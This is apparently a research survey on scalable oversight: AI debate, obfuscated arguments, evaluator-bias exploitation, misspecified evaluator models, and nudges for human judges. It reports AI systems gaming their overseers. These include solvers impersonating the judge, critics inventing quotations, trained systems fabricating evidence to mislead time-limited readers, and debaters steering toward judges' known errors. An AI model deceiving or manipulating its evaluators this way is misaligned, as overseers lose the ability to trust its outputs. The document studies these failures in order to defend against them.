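A check helps only if the evaluator understands what its result proves. In an experiment with AI judges, a researcher generated page-long descriptions of three imaginary worlds and 106 questions about them. Two AI debaters could read the description. The judge could not, but it could ask a fact-checking model a limited number of yes-or-no questions about it. Each entry in the table is the percentage of 318 debates that the dishonest debater won.

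| Questions allowed | Stronger judge | Weaker judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 18.6 |
| 1 | 8.8 | 21.4 |
| 2 | 9.4 | 26.1 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 23.0 |

For the stronger judge, a single question raised the number of wrong verdicts from 6 to 28. In a smaller test with 20 questions, this judge made no mistakes in 39 debates.

The researcher read the debates that judges got right without fact-checking and wrong with it. The stronger judge usually asked about a true claim by the honest debater, which the fact-checker wrongly contradicted. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't mention whether it was disputed, and the fact-checker answered no. The weaker judge usually confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, then trusted the rest of that debater's case. This resembles the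 confirmation bias that Recchia and colleagues suspected in people.

A single fact-check is often weak evidence of which debater is honest, so a judge who treats the result as decisive will often be wrong. Suppose an honest debater's statements are true 95 percent of the time and a dishonest one's 80 percent, since a good lie is mostly true. If the judge starts with no idea who is honest, a passed check raises the chance that the debater who made the statement is honest only from 50 to 54 percent. A failed check is stronger evidence, raising the chance that the debater is dishonest from 50 to 80 percent. But if the fact-checker also rejects one in ten true statements, a failed check raises that chance to only 66 percent.

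People may interpret checks better than these models did, and nobody has repeated the experiment with human judges. Still, the result may be a reason to show judges evidence as well as verdicts. A judge who had seen the passage about the penalty could have noticed that it didn't contradict the honest debater.

To handle claims that couldn't be checked, Kenton and colleagues told their AI judge to reject any mathematical solution that relied on an advanced outside result without proving it, because the solver might cite results that don't exist. The judge then doesn't have to verify such claims, but an honest solver has to write a longer argument, with more steps to check.

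### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

So far the difficulty has been getting the evaluator to look in the right place, but in some debates nobody can tell her where that is. AISI points to human debate studies at OpenAI, which Barnes reported in 2020, where dishonest debaters could win through ambiguous language or obfuscation. Clearer rules helped against ambiguity, but the OpenAI team found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, in which a false conclusion rests on so many plausible steps that neither debater can find the mistake.

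The simplest example is factoring, which means finding smaller numbers that divide a given number. Quick tests can show that a number has factors without revealing them, even when the number is hundreds of digits long and neither debater can factor it.

1. The dishonest debater says the number has no factors apart from itself and 1. A quick test tells both debaters that this is false.
2. The dishonest debater divides the claim in two: there are no factors below some value X, and there are none above it. If both parts were true, the conclusion would follow.
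3. The honest debater knows that at least one part is false. To say which, the honest debater would have to know roughly where a factor lies, and neither debater does.
4. The honest debater guesses. The dishonest debater splits that part again, and the same thing happens.
5. The debate ends at a small range of numbers that the judge can check. It almost certainly contains no factor, so the dishonest debater appears to have been right.

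If the number has one pair of prime factors, ten rounds of splitting into equally plausible halves produce 1,024 ranges, and at most two of them contain a factor. An honest debater who has to guess therefore has at most a 1 in 512 chance of reaching a range that contains one.

The judge can't rule against all arguments like this, because an honest debater may also need a long argument, and a dishonest opponent can claim that it must contain a mistake somewhere. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, the judge sees a complicated argument, a vague objection, and a step that turns out to be fine when she checks it.

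In the factoring example, the honest debater could explain that testing for factors is easy but finding them is hard, so failing to find a mistake is less suspicious. The OpenAI team thought real cases would be harder to recognise. They believed they could construct a false argument that looked much like an honest one for every physics question they studied. They had not systematically tested this on other experts, so it is unclear how often a specialist with more time would find the flaw.

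Such arguments satisfy the assumption that every bad argument has a flaw someone could explain. In the factoring example, the explanation would be a factor, but nobody can find it during the debate. Debate therefore needs the stronger assumption that an honest debater can find the flaw with the time and ability available.

Recursive decomposition has the same weakness. An AI system can split a question into parts that it can't answer, fill in plausible answers, and combine them into a false conclusion. Someone who sees only a few of the parts can't distinguish this from a sound decomposition.

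A more diligent judge would make little difference. In an argument with 1,000 steps and one flaw, checking 50 steps at random finds the flaw 5 percent of the time. Paying the judge to check 100 raises this to 10 percent. Requiring a different kind of argument is more effective. If a conclusion can be false only when at least a tenth of the argument's 1,000 steps are wrong, checking 50 at random will expose a false conclusion more than 99 percent of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' stability requirement for prover-estimator debate relies on the same idea.

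### Steering a debate towards the judge's mistakes

A dishonest debater can also win when the flaw is visible, provided the judge doesn't recognise it. Suppose the debater in the tram example wants to argue that the old bridge can carry trams. One argument depends on the works contract, and the judge's final question would be whether a contract to strengthen the northern span shows that the bridge is strong enough. Another depends on an engineering formula, and a third on records of heavy lorries that have crossed safely. A debater who can predict which final question people tend to get wrong can choose the argument that leads to it.

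Even a judge who makes few mistakes is vulnerable to this. Suppose there are 50 possible arguments for the false claim, each leading to a different final question, and people have a 2 percent chance of misjudging each question. A debater who picks an argument at random wins 2 percent of the time, but one who knows which questions people misjudge wins if there is at least one among the 50, which has a 64 percent chance if the mistakes are independent. Irving met the same problem when trying to set a limit on human error.

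According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. Voudouris and colleagues consider it crucial to test protocols on the worst claims a debater could reach. They leave open how well calibrated jurors' confidence needs to be, how diverse a jury should be, whether jurors should discuss the case, and whether juries should mix people with AI systems.

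An example shows why diversity helps. Suppose the wording of the works contract misleads 80 percent of laypeople but only 10 percent of lawyers. A jury of three laypeople will reach the wrong verdict 90 percent of the time, more often than one layperson alone. Replacing one of them with a lawyer reduces this to 67 percent, and replacing two reduces it to 15 percent.

But the debater can adapt to the jury. If it has two lawyers and a layperson, a technical question about steel may mislead more of them than a question about a contract. Diversity helps to the extent that it reduces the number of questions that would mislead most of the jury. If the debater can still find such questions, the jury's average accuracy is a poor guide to the result.

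Adding more jurors of the same kind achieves much less. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small AI models as judges, gives a formula for how much the share of wrong votes varies by chance:

variance = ε(1 − ε) · [1 + (K − 1)ρ] ÷ K

If jurors' errors are uncorrelated, doubling the size of the jury halves the variance. If the correlation is 0.5, even an enormous jury has as much variance as two independent jurors. In the study's tests, the best panel of three models was right 89.61 percent of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model.

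Discussion doesn't reliably correct a shared mistake either. Carro and colleagues found that it helped diverse panels of seven AI judges, but not panels in which every judge ran on the same model. In the same-model panels, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

A model of the evaluator could help designers find the questions that people misjudge before a debater finds them. The model would have to cover more than effort, since people misjudge some questions however carefully they read.

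### Questions that stay hard after splitting

Some questions can't be broken down into smaller ones that a person can simply look up. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants to know whether a new AI system is scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. Part of the evidence is an experiment on a different model, so one of the smaller questions is how relevant that experiment is to the new system. Experts may disagree about this, and a wrong answer could invalidate every safety assessment that cites the experiment.

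Bowkis and colleagues think splitting can still help if people judge each piece more reliably than they would judge the whole, but they leave open how often this is true in alignment research. The condition is demanding when there are 20 pieces. If people judge the whole question correctly 70 percent of the time and every piece has to be judged correctly, splitting helps only if they are right about each piece more than 98 percent of the time.

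An evaluator can answer every smaller question correctly and still reach a wrong conclusion. Suppose four studies each have a 20 percent chance of failing to detect that a system is dangerous. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that all four miss the danger is 0.16 percent. Now suppose all four rely on the same assumption about how AI systems behave, and all fail if it is false. If the assumption has a 10 percent chance of being false, each study can still have a 20 percent chance of failing, but the chance that they all fail rises to about 10 percent, more than 60 times as high. An evaluator who judged each study correctly but treated their failures as unrelated would be far too confident that the system is safe.

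Combining fewer pieces is one way to limit the problem. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an AI system could produce a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. If it picked out the most important existing studies instead, the developer would have to trust its judgment about which ones matter. A second AI system would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and the developer would score the new studies by how accurate its predictions were. People could check this smaller set more easily, although a mistake repeated throughout the original research could carry over into it.

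The tram report could contain the same kind of problem. Its passenger forecast and its estimate of tax revenue might both depend on one projection of the city's growth. If separate evaluators judge the two sections, each could reasonably call hers sound, and neither would have reason to mention that a mistake in that projection could undermine both.

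## Does a model of the evaluator hold up when AI is trained against it?

Developers fit a model of the evaluator to her past verdicts, but training then changes what she has to judge. An AI system in training varies its answers and repeats whatever earns approval. If an error in the model lets poor answers through, the system will tend to find them. This is the strongest objection to building protocols around such a model.

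The checking example shows how this could happen. Suppose a developer finds that longer answers take more effort to check, and so limits answers to 200 words. In the model, the effort of checking an answer of that length is 0.2. If the system is right 90 percent of the time, a check has an expected benefit of 0.6, so the developer expects the evaluator to check every answer and miss errors in 4 percent of them.

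But suppose the effort of checking actually comes from following references to other documents, and length predicted effort in the old answers only because longer answers contained more references. Under the word limit, the system learns to pack references into short answers, because answers that she doesn't check win approval more often. The real effort rises to 0.8 and she accepts everything, so errors get through in 10 percent of answers, while the model still predicts 4 percent.

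The developer could extend the evaluator model to account for references, but training would then favour whatever else the model leaves out. Researchers use the term "misspecification" for a mismatch between the assumed model of a person and how she behaves. They have mostly studied it in work on inferring people's preferences from their behaviour.

### Preferences and mistakes can look the same

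A developer who wants to correct for an evaluator's shortcuts has to decide which verdicts reflect her values and which are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that her behaviour alone isn't enough to decide this. They model a person as a reward function R, which gives the value she places on each outcome, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all her biases. A pair (p, R) fits her observed behaviour π whenever p(R) = π.

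Suppose an evaluator always approves the longer of two answers. Several pairs fit:

- She values accuracy, and uses length as a shortcut for judging it.
- She values length, and chooses perfectly.
- She hates length, and always chooses what she likes least.
- She values nothing, and picks the longer answer out of habit.

Even an observer who knew every choice she would ever make couldn't tell these pairs apart. Giving her more time or higher pay doesn't help by itself, because each pair can also reproduce her response to the change. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that a system acting without further assumptions can't rule out doing very badly. Whatever it does, under some reward function that fits the evidence, its loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

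Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't help here. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. The absurd explanations are among the shortest, because they need little more than a record of the behaviour itself, while a realistic one has to specify both her values and her biases. Reversing the sign of both parts also gives an explanation of about the same length with exactly the opposite values. (The argument is only partly formal, because program length depends on the programming language.)

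Inferring people's values from their behaviour therefore requires an added assumption about how the two are related. Resource rationality could provide one, since it allows only planners that make good use of limited time and effort. Armstrong and Mindermann mentioned this possibility but thought it extremely difficult to apply in practice. They also objected that it would assume human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

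That objection is weaker for oversight than for human values in general. When the evaluator is judging the load limit of a bridge, a developer can reasonably assume that she wants the right answer and would like to save effort, and can compare her verdict with the survey. The objection applies again when she is judging whether the tram line is worth its cost. If she favours the cheaper scheme, she may be avoiding a complicated calculation or may care more about cost, and the developer can't tell which from a record of her choices.

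### How much harm does a small error do?

Every model of a person will be somewhat wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the goals a developer infers using it. In their set-up, the developer chooses the goals that make the person's observed choices most probable under the model.

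A discouraging result is that when choices lie on a continuous scale, there is always a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose goals the developer gets badly wrong. Suppose evaluators score answers from 0 to 1. According to the model, people who like an answer spread their scores evenly between 0.8 and 0.9, and people who dislike it almost always score it between 0.1 and 0.2. A developer who sees a score of 0.8731 concludes that the evaluator liked the answer. But suppose one in a thousand scores from people who dislike an answer falls within a band a millionth wide around 0.8731. That exact score is then about a hundred times more likely to come from someone who disliked the answer, even though the model is right about nearly everyone.

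Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk has to sit exactly where the data happen to fall. They also prove a more encouraging result:

𝔼[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) · 𝔼ₛ[D(π* ‖ π̃)]

θ* stands for the person's true goals and θ̃ for the inferred ones. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the person's real behaviour π* differs from the model's prediction π̃. The average on the right covers the situations s that she meets. Halving the model's average error therefore halves the limit on the error in the inferred goals.

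The result requires a condition called log-concavity, and c measures how strongly it holds. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make her switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, but many natural biases satisfy it.

They tested the result on simulated people who were short-sighted or misunderstood their surroundings, and on data from ten real people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. As the researchers moved their model from near-perfect play towards how people actually played, their estimate of where the players were trying to land improved. They found no case where a small error in the model led to a disastrous estimate.

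These players had no opponent trying to exploit their mistakes. The limit also depends on an average over situations, and training can change how often each situation occurs. Suppose a model of an evaluator is exactly right in 99 situations out of 100 and has a divergence of 2 in the remaining one. Its average divergence is 0.02. If the system learns to create that one situation half the time, the average rises to 1, and the limit from verdicts collected after that is 50 times as loose. Irving faced a similar choice about which distribution of questions should set the limit on human error.

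The discouraging theorem doesn't prove that training will find a disastrous case, though. The theorem allows the person's quirks to take whatever form does the most damage to the data, but a system in training has to work with the quirks evaluators really have. There may be few that are both small enough for a good model to miss and large enough to exploit.

### Using what the evaluator believed

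Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting an evaluator's verdict as a judgment of what the evaluator thinks the AI system did. In an early experiment, people watching a video of a simulated robot hand sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of a ball, because it seemed to be holding the ball. A developer who knows they believed this can learn from their approval that grasping the ball is good, and reward the system only when it actually grasps the ball.

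Lang and Forré describe the AI's behaviour by its features, such as whether a program works or has a security hole. Let λ be the list of features the behaviour really has, ε the list the evaluator believes it has, and R the value she places on each feature. Then:

real value = ⟨λ, R⟩

her rating = ⟨ε, R⟩

The brackets mean multiplying each feature by its value and adding the results. In a simplified version of their programming example, suppose the evaluator values a working program at 3 and a security hole at −5. All three programs below work.

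| Program | Security hole | She notices it | Her rating | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | – | 3 | 3 |
| B | Yes | No | 3 | −2 |
| C | Yes | Yes | −2 | −2 |

A developer who sees only A and B, and assumes the evaluator noticed everything, will conclude that security holes don't matter to her. If the developer adds C under the same assumption, the best fit puts the value of a security hole at −2.5, halfway between the evaluator's two reactions. A developer who knows what the evaluator noticed can compare A with C, get the correct value of −5, and apply it to B as well.

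Without C, knowing her beliefs wouldn't be enough. She never thought a program she was rating had a security hole, so her ratings would be consistent with any value for security holes, including a positive value that would train the system to add them. The method therefore requires evaluators to notice every kind of relevant flaw at least some of the time.

A model of the evaluator's effort could supply part of ε by predicting which flaws she would have read far enough to notice. Giving her plenty of time on a sample of programs, or planting flaws that are easier to see, would produce more cases like C. Neither measure helps with the kinds of flaw that nobody recognises, and training for approval favours those.

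The model of the evaluator's beliefs doesn't have to be exact. Lang and Forré prove that it is enough for the model to "cover" the true one, meaning that it can reproduce both her ratings and the real values, whatever she cares about. It can include distinctions she never makes. But a more flexible model may leave several sets of values consistent with her ratings. If they all imply the same judgement of how good each piece of behaviour is, the developer can safely use that judgement.

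To build such a model, they suggest using a capable AI's internal representations as the list of features. A developer would fit a scoring rule to the evaluator's ratings, using representations that match her limited understanding, then apply the same rule to the AI's full representations. To imitate her understanding, the developer could show the AI only what she saw, instruct it to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version.

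Nobody has tested this proposal yet. Lang and Forré call the imitation step its most speculative part, because telling a model to answer like a person may change its output without changing its internal representations. They also point out that training a system on the inferred values can change its behaviour enough to make those values unreliable, even if they seemed accurate before. Their method could remove many errors before training starts, but the system could still exploit the ones that remain.

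### Training on an accurate model of a shortcut

An accurate model of evaluators can also cause harm if developers use it as the target of training. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reward for passing the two simplest tests was in effect a small model of how students check code. The researchers later found that its correlation with the students' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one student and another and 0.49 between students and the true answers. The model therefore predicted a student's verdict almost as well as another student's verdict did.

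After the system trained on it, the students' verdicts were wrong 46 percent of the time, up from 31 percent. A more accurate model of the same shortcut might well have raised the error rate further.

In the reading task, the problem persisted even when Wen and colleagues trained the reward model on verdicts from people who had no time limit. After the system was trained with this reward model, time-limited readers accepted 65 percent of its wrong answers, up from 41 percent. The system had learned to select misleading evidence, invent evidence, and build arguments that were consistent but untrue. Both tasks used automatic stand-ins for people during training, so a system trained directly on people's judgments might learn different tricks.

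Looking inside the system didn't reveal the problem either. A detector had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on programs that had become misleading through ordinary training.

How a developer uses a model of shortcuts therefore matters as much as the model's accuracy. A developer who knows that students run only two or three simple tests could give them harder ones, instead of rewarding programs that pass the simple ones. The harder tests would check the system more thoroughly, though it would still gain by finding whatever they missed.

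### Rhetoric aimed at known biases

An opponent arguing against the AI system might expose such tricks to the evaluator. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric can sway people even when they hear both sides. They used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, using the same pool of facts.

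The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit one of four biases: anchoring on early information, overlooking bad logic, being impressed by jargon, or preferring longer arguments. The rewritten side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate, either original or rewritten, and earned an extra 50 cents for naming the culprit.

Across all four biases, the rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The first speaker was chosen by 67 percent of judges when that speaker used the rhetoric, compared with 50 percent when the second speaker used it. The reported shift is about half of this 17-point difference.

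| Bias | Shift towards the side using it (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Overlooked fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

None of the individual results is statistically significant, because only a fraction of participants saw each kind of rhetoric. The experiment therefore supports the claim that such rhetoric works in general, but it can't rank the biases or show that any one of them mattered.

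A model of effort would help explain some of these shifts. Jargon and length make an argument harder to check, and anchoring can result from stopping too soon. Bad logic fits less obviously, since a judge may read a flawed argument carefully and still accept it. However, the experiment didn't test effort. Participants had to wait a minimum time on every speech, which limited how much they could skip.

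The size of the shift also depends on how the researchers chose the debates. They showed each debate to six AI judges and kept it only if the rhetoric changed at least one verdict in the intended direction and none in the other. The result therefore applies to rhetoric that has already been tested and improved, and ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. This selection process reasonably imitates training, which also selects what works, but a system in training would get many more attempts.

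The opponent was also at a disadvantage because Liu and colleagues left its speeches unchanged, so it answered the original arguments and couldn't point out the manipulation. An opponent that could respond to the altered speeches might reduce the effect or use the same tricks. The experiment doesn't show how often training would lead a system to use this rhetoric, because here the rhetoric came from instructions.

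Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order. But each story used the same order in every version, with that debater speaking first in two stories and second in two others. The culprits in the first two stories may have been easier to identify.

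Even so, a shift of 8.6 points is almost as large as debate's advantage over consultancy in earlier experiments, which was nine or ten points. A dishonest debater with well-chosen rhetoric might therefore cancel much of that advantage, though the tasks were too different for an exact comparison.

### Would AI judges be harder to exploit?

An AI judge avoids some of the problems of modelling a person. It doesn't get tired, and a developer can test it on millions of cases before training begins. But the system being trained also tries answers on the judge, and is rewarded for each one the judge approves.

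When Kenton and colleagues trained a system without a critic, it learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. About 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments less than a third of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 percent of the way through. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. This resembles an evaluator who gives up on checking, although the researchers never retrained the judge and only the solutions it evaluated had changed.

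Training a critic alongside the solver prevented the impersonation. The critic's objections had a limit of 50 to 150 words, which shows that a designer can benefit from knowing that a judge prefers length, even without a full theory of the judge. The limit also has a drawback, because some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain.

The critic's instructions mattered little. In one version, the researchers told it to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious flaws. But it received more reward when the solver lost, so it ended up raising minor objections just as often as a critic told to attack.

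The critic behaved worse when the judge was weaker. When Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its evaluations to fewer than 50 words, the critic learned to make up quotations and accuse the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy nearly to the level reached with the stronger judge and a single objection. Extra rounds may therefore be most useful when the judge can check little, provided the other side can expose false claims.

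In preliminary runs, a critic that stayed fixed while the solver trained did no better than having no critic, and sometimes did worse. A model of the evaluator that is fitted once, before training, may have the same problem, so developers would probably have to update it as the system changed.

A second study, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, shows that a critic doesn't always help, even without training. It tested five combinations of a stronger AI debater and a weaker AI judge on programming and logic problems. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the critic had no hidden text to reveal. In three combinations, adding a critic improved verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a measure that counts right and wrong answers equally, and the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. In the other two, the critic made no clear difference.

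The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In all five combinations, the debater was better at checking answers than at producing them, but that alone was not enough for the critic to help. In a test on programming problems, two independent advisers arguing for their answers did not match one adviser and a critic.

The judge also had to check the critic's claims for itself. In a sample of correct verdicts from the three successful combinations, judges did so in 91 to 100 percent of full debates. In the other two, adding a critic reduced checking from 82 to 31 percent in one and from 67 to 53 percent in the other. These judges mostly summarised the critic's objections instead of working through the problem. The study covered only five combinations, and the two conditions always held or failed together, so it can't separate the effect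 of a better critic from the effect of a more careful judge.

Human oversight will often satisfy the first condition, because AI critics will know more than the evaluator. The second is more doubtful, since an evaluator trying to save effort may check less when the critic is usually right.

AI judges that replace people also need to be checked. Kenton and colleagues could see when their judge was being fooled in mathematics because they had answer keys, but they warn that persuasive nonsense may be harder to catch on subjective questions. A judge trained to imitate human verdicts can also learn people's shortcuts. An AI judge is therefore most useful for work that people have no time to do, with people checking some of its verdicts.

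### Does publishing a model help manipulators?

Designers need to know which shortcuts evaluators take, but the same knowledge could help someone mislead the evaluators. How much it helps depends on who is trying to mislead them.

A system in training doesn't much need a published model of the evaluator. The solver in Kenton and colleagues' experiment learned to impersonate the judge through trial and error. Designers depend more on published knowledge, because they must choose a protocol before seeing how a system will try to beat it. This favours publication, although an AI system that has read about the evaluator's shortcuts may start with a better idea of what to try, or recognise a test more easily.

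People who want to manipulate others with existing AI systems have more to gain. Liu and colleagues got persuasive rhetoric from a language model using only definitions, criteria and example sentences, and screened the results with AI judges alone before any person saw them. They have released their debates and methods, which someone could adapt for propaganda without training a model. Developers could also use them to test protocols or teach judges what to look for.

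Recognising biased rhetoric seems to help people resist it. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the 88 participants (only 30 percent) who correctly identified which side was using it chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the others. But those 88 may have read more carefully or seen clumsier rhetoric, so the result doesn't prove that a warning would protect everyone else.

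The safest defences work even if the manipulator knows about them. Suppose an evaluator reads the first ten claims in a report closely and ignores the other ten. A system that chooses the order can put its one false claim near the end, where she will never reach it. If software shuffles the claims, she will reach the false one half the time, whatever the system knows about her. The designer needs a model of her attention to see why order matters, but doesn't need to keep the model secret. (Shuffling works only for claims that she can judge separately.)

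There is a stronger case for keeping details about particular evaluators private, such as how many claims they read and which answers contain planted errors. A propagandist would gain little from knowing that people get tired, because that is already widely known, but could use the exact point at which a given group of reviewers stops reading.

A system trained on evaluators' verdicts will soon learn these details even if they are kept secret. Suppose an evaluator catches 60 percent of the false claims in the first half of a report and none in the second. After five false claims in each half, there is a 99 percent chance that she has caught at least one in the first half, and the system has begun to get more reward for putting them in the second.

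## Have designs that take effort into account improved judgments?

Designs derived from a model of effort have improved people's decisions, but the clearest results come from laboratory games in which nobody tried to mislead the players. Oversight researchers have mostly changed how much effort a judgment takes without fitting a model to the people who make it, and their results are mixed.

### Choosing what to make easy

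A nudge is a change in how options are presented that leaves all of them available, such as enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. Designers usually find nudges by intuition and trial and error. Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2020), in *Optimal nudging*, derived them from a resource-rational model in four steps:

1. Describe the decision, including the effort of each thought, as a metalevel Markov decision process.
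2. List the changes a designer could make, such as making some thoughts easier.
3. Choose a goal, which could be better decisions, better decisions with less effort, or more people picking a particular option.
4. Search for the change that best achieves the goal, given what the model predicts people will do.

In a test of the method, 150 people repeatedly chose among six gambles. Each gamble had three possible payoffs, and players paid up to four points for each hidden payoff they revealed. Revealing every payoff in a game would have cost 36 points on average, and the researchers could cut prices by a total of six points per game. In half of the games, a program placed the discounts where the model predicted they would help most, and in the other half it placed them at random. The discounts were hard to notice because prices varied anyway.

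| Average points per game | Random discounts | Discounts placed by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from the chosen gamble | 85.54 | 93.14 |
| Spent on revealing payoffs | 3.99 | 3.48 |
| Net score | 81.55 | 89.66 |

Someone choosing blindly would have averaged a little over 75 points, so the model's discounts more than doubled what people gained by looking.

Random placement is easy to beat, though. A later paper, *Optimal Nudging for Cognitively Bounded Agents* (2023), compared the method with a sensible rule of thumb. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) describes the experiment. Players chose one of five baskets, knowing what each of five prizes was worth but not how many of each a basket held. They could spend two points to reveal one of these counts, and each game began with six already revealed. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes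 and Singh, 2026) reports the human scores.

| Numbers shown free | Average score |
|---|---|
| Six at random | 163 |
| Three at random and the three most extreme | 170 |
| Three at random and three chosen by the model | 175 |

A player who chooses blindly earns 150 points. Using a model of the player to select what to show raised scores by 12 points over random selection. Showing extreme values, which requires no such model, raised them by 7, so the remaining 5 points are a better measure of the modelling's benefit.

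These gains may also be hard to repeat in oversight. In the gambling game, the program had access to every hidden payoff when it placed the discounts, but a designer of oversight doesn't know where the error is. The designer would have to rely on possible errors flagged by a critic or on where past errors occurred. The game also made each step of a player's thinking visible as a click, while a designer usually has to infer what an evaluator is thinking. Callaway and colleagues acknowledge this second problem but expect that even a heavily simplified model could produce useful nudges.

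Choosing a goal for the design is also harder in oversight, because the evaluator and the developer have different stakes. Suppose an evaluator would gain 0.6 points on average from checking either of two claims. Checking the first takes effort worth 0.4 points and checking the second takes 0.8, so she checks only the first. The designer can reduce the effort for one of them by 0.3. Helping with the first claim leaves her 0.3 points better off but catches no more errors, because she already checks it. Helping with the second leaves her only 0.1 points better off, but she now checks both. A designer who maximises her reward minus her effort would therefore help with the first claim, even though helping with the second would be better for the developer.

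The same methods could also mislead people. In another experiment from the 2023 project, players could reveal the numbers for one of three prizes at a third of the usual price. They correctly looked there first 94 percent of the time when that prize was the most valuable, but they also did so 57 percent of the time when it wasn't. An AI system that controls which evidence is easiest to reach could draw evaluators away from the evidence that matters.

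### Teaching people where to look first

A designer can also leave the task unchanged and teach people a better way to do it. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (Callaway, Jain and colleagues, 2022), participants guided a spider across a web in three moves, collecting rewards. The first move could gain or lose up to $4 in the game and the last up to $48, and looking at any reward beforehand cost $1. A program computed the resource-rational strategy, which is to look at the final rewards first and stop after finding a $48 reward.

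People then practised with an automated tutor. After a poor click, it showed them which click would have been better and made them wait, longer for worse mistakes. The table gives their later scores without the tutor, on a scale where 0 is choosing a path at random and 100 is the best strategy or a close approximation to it.

| Test | Trained by the tutor | Practised alone |
|---|---|---|
| Same task | 94.4 | 77.0 |
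| Longer task | 74.6 | 57.5 |
| Longer task, a day later | 81.2 | 57.6 |
| Planning a road trip | 52.2 | 43.9 |

People who were told only which path they should have taken scored 73.5 on the original task, no better than people who practised alone. This is discouraging for oversight, where evaluators rarely learn even whether a verdict was right.

The small gain on the road trip suggests that evaluators would need to train on something close to their real work. In a follow-up, people kept using the strategy where it was no longer especially effective, and Callaway and colleagues want that problem solved before anyone uses such tutors in the real world. The problem would be worse if an AI system were trained against the evaluators. If a tutor taught evaluators of transport reports to check the load limits first and stop if those were right, the system would learn to put its errors elsewhere.

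*Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (Consul, Heindrich and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to larger problems. Participants planned flights through a network of airports. Those who first watched ten demonstrations of a computer-derived strategy averaged 204 points per trial, compared with 177 for those who had only practised. Tutors built for smaller versions of the problem gave no clear benefit.

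A second experiment was closer to the problem of rare errors in oversight. Every route to a destination passed through an airport with a 10 percent chance of a 1,500-point loss. The best strategy was to pick a destination, check that airport and choose another destination if the loss was there. People who watched this strategy averaged −27 points, compared with −103 for those who had practised alone. The strategy averages about 51, so they had learned only part of it. Another group watched a strategy that came from a simpler program and never changed destination. They averaged −94, which was not significantly better than practising alone. People may learn nothing useful from a strategy derived from a model that leaves out an important option.

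There may be better ways to teach a complicated strategy than demonstrating it. Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, translated computer-derived strategies into flowcharts. The flowcharts improved people's decisions in three kinds of planning problem and worked better than training people with feedback on their performance. An evaluator could consult such a flowchart while working.

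### Changing effort without a fitted model

Several designs from before 2025 changed how people spend effort on AI output without estimating what that effort is worth to them. The AI systems in those studies are now far out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the designs could be used with any system.

One design makes people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran an experiment with 199 participants to test this and two similar ways of making people think. The designs reduced overreliance compared with showing people the AI's recommendation and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, as a model of effort would predict.

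Committing to an answer first keeps evaluators from accepting the AI's answer without thinking about the question, but it can't give them knowledge they lack. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' main study also gave their own probabilities before seeing GPT-4's answer, and many still seem to have followed it. An evaluator who finds the prompt tiresome can also enter a quick guess and then defer to the AI.

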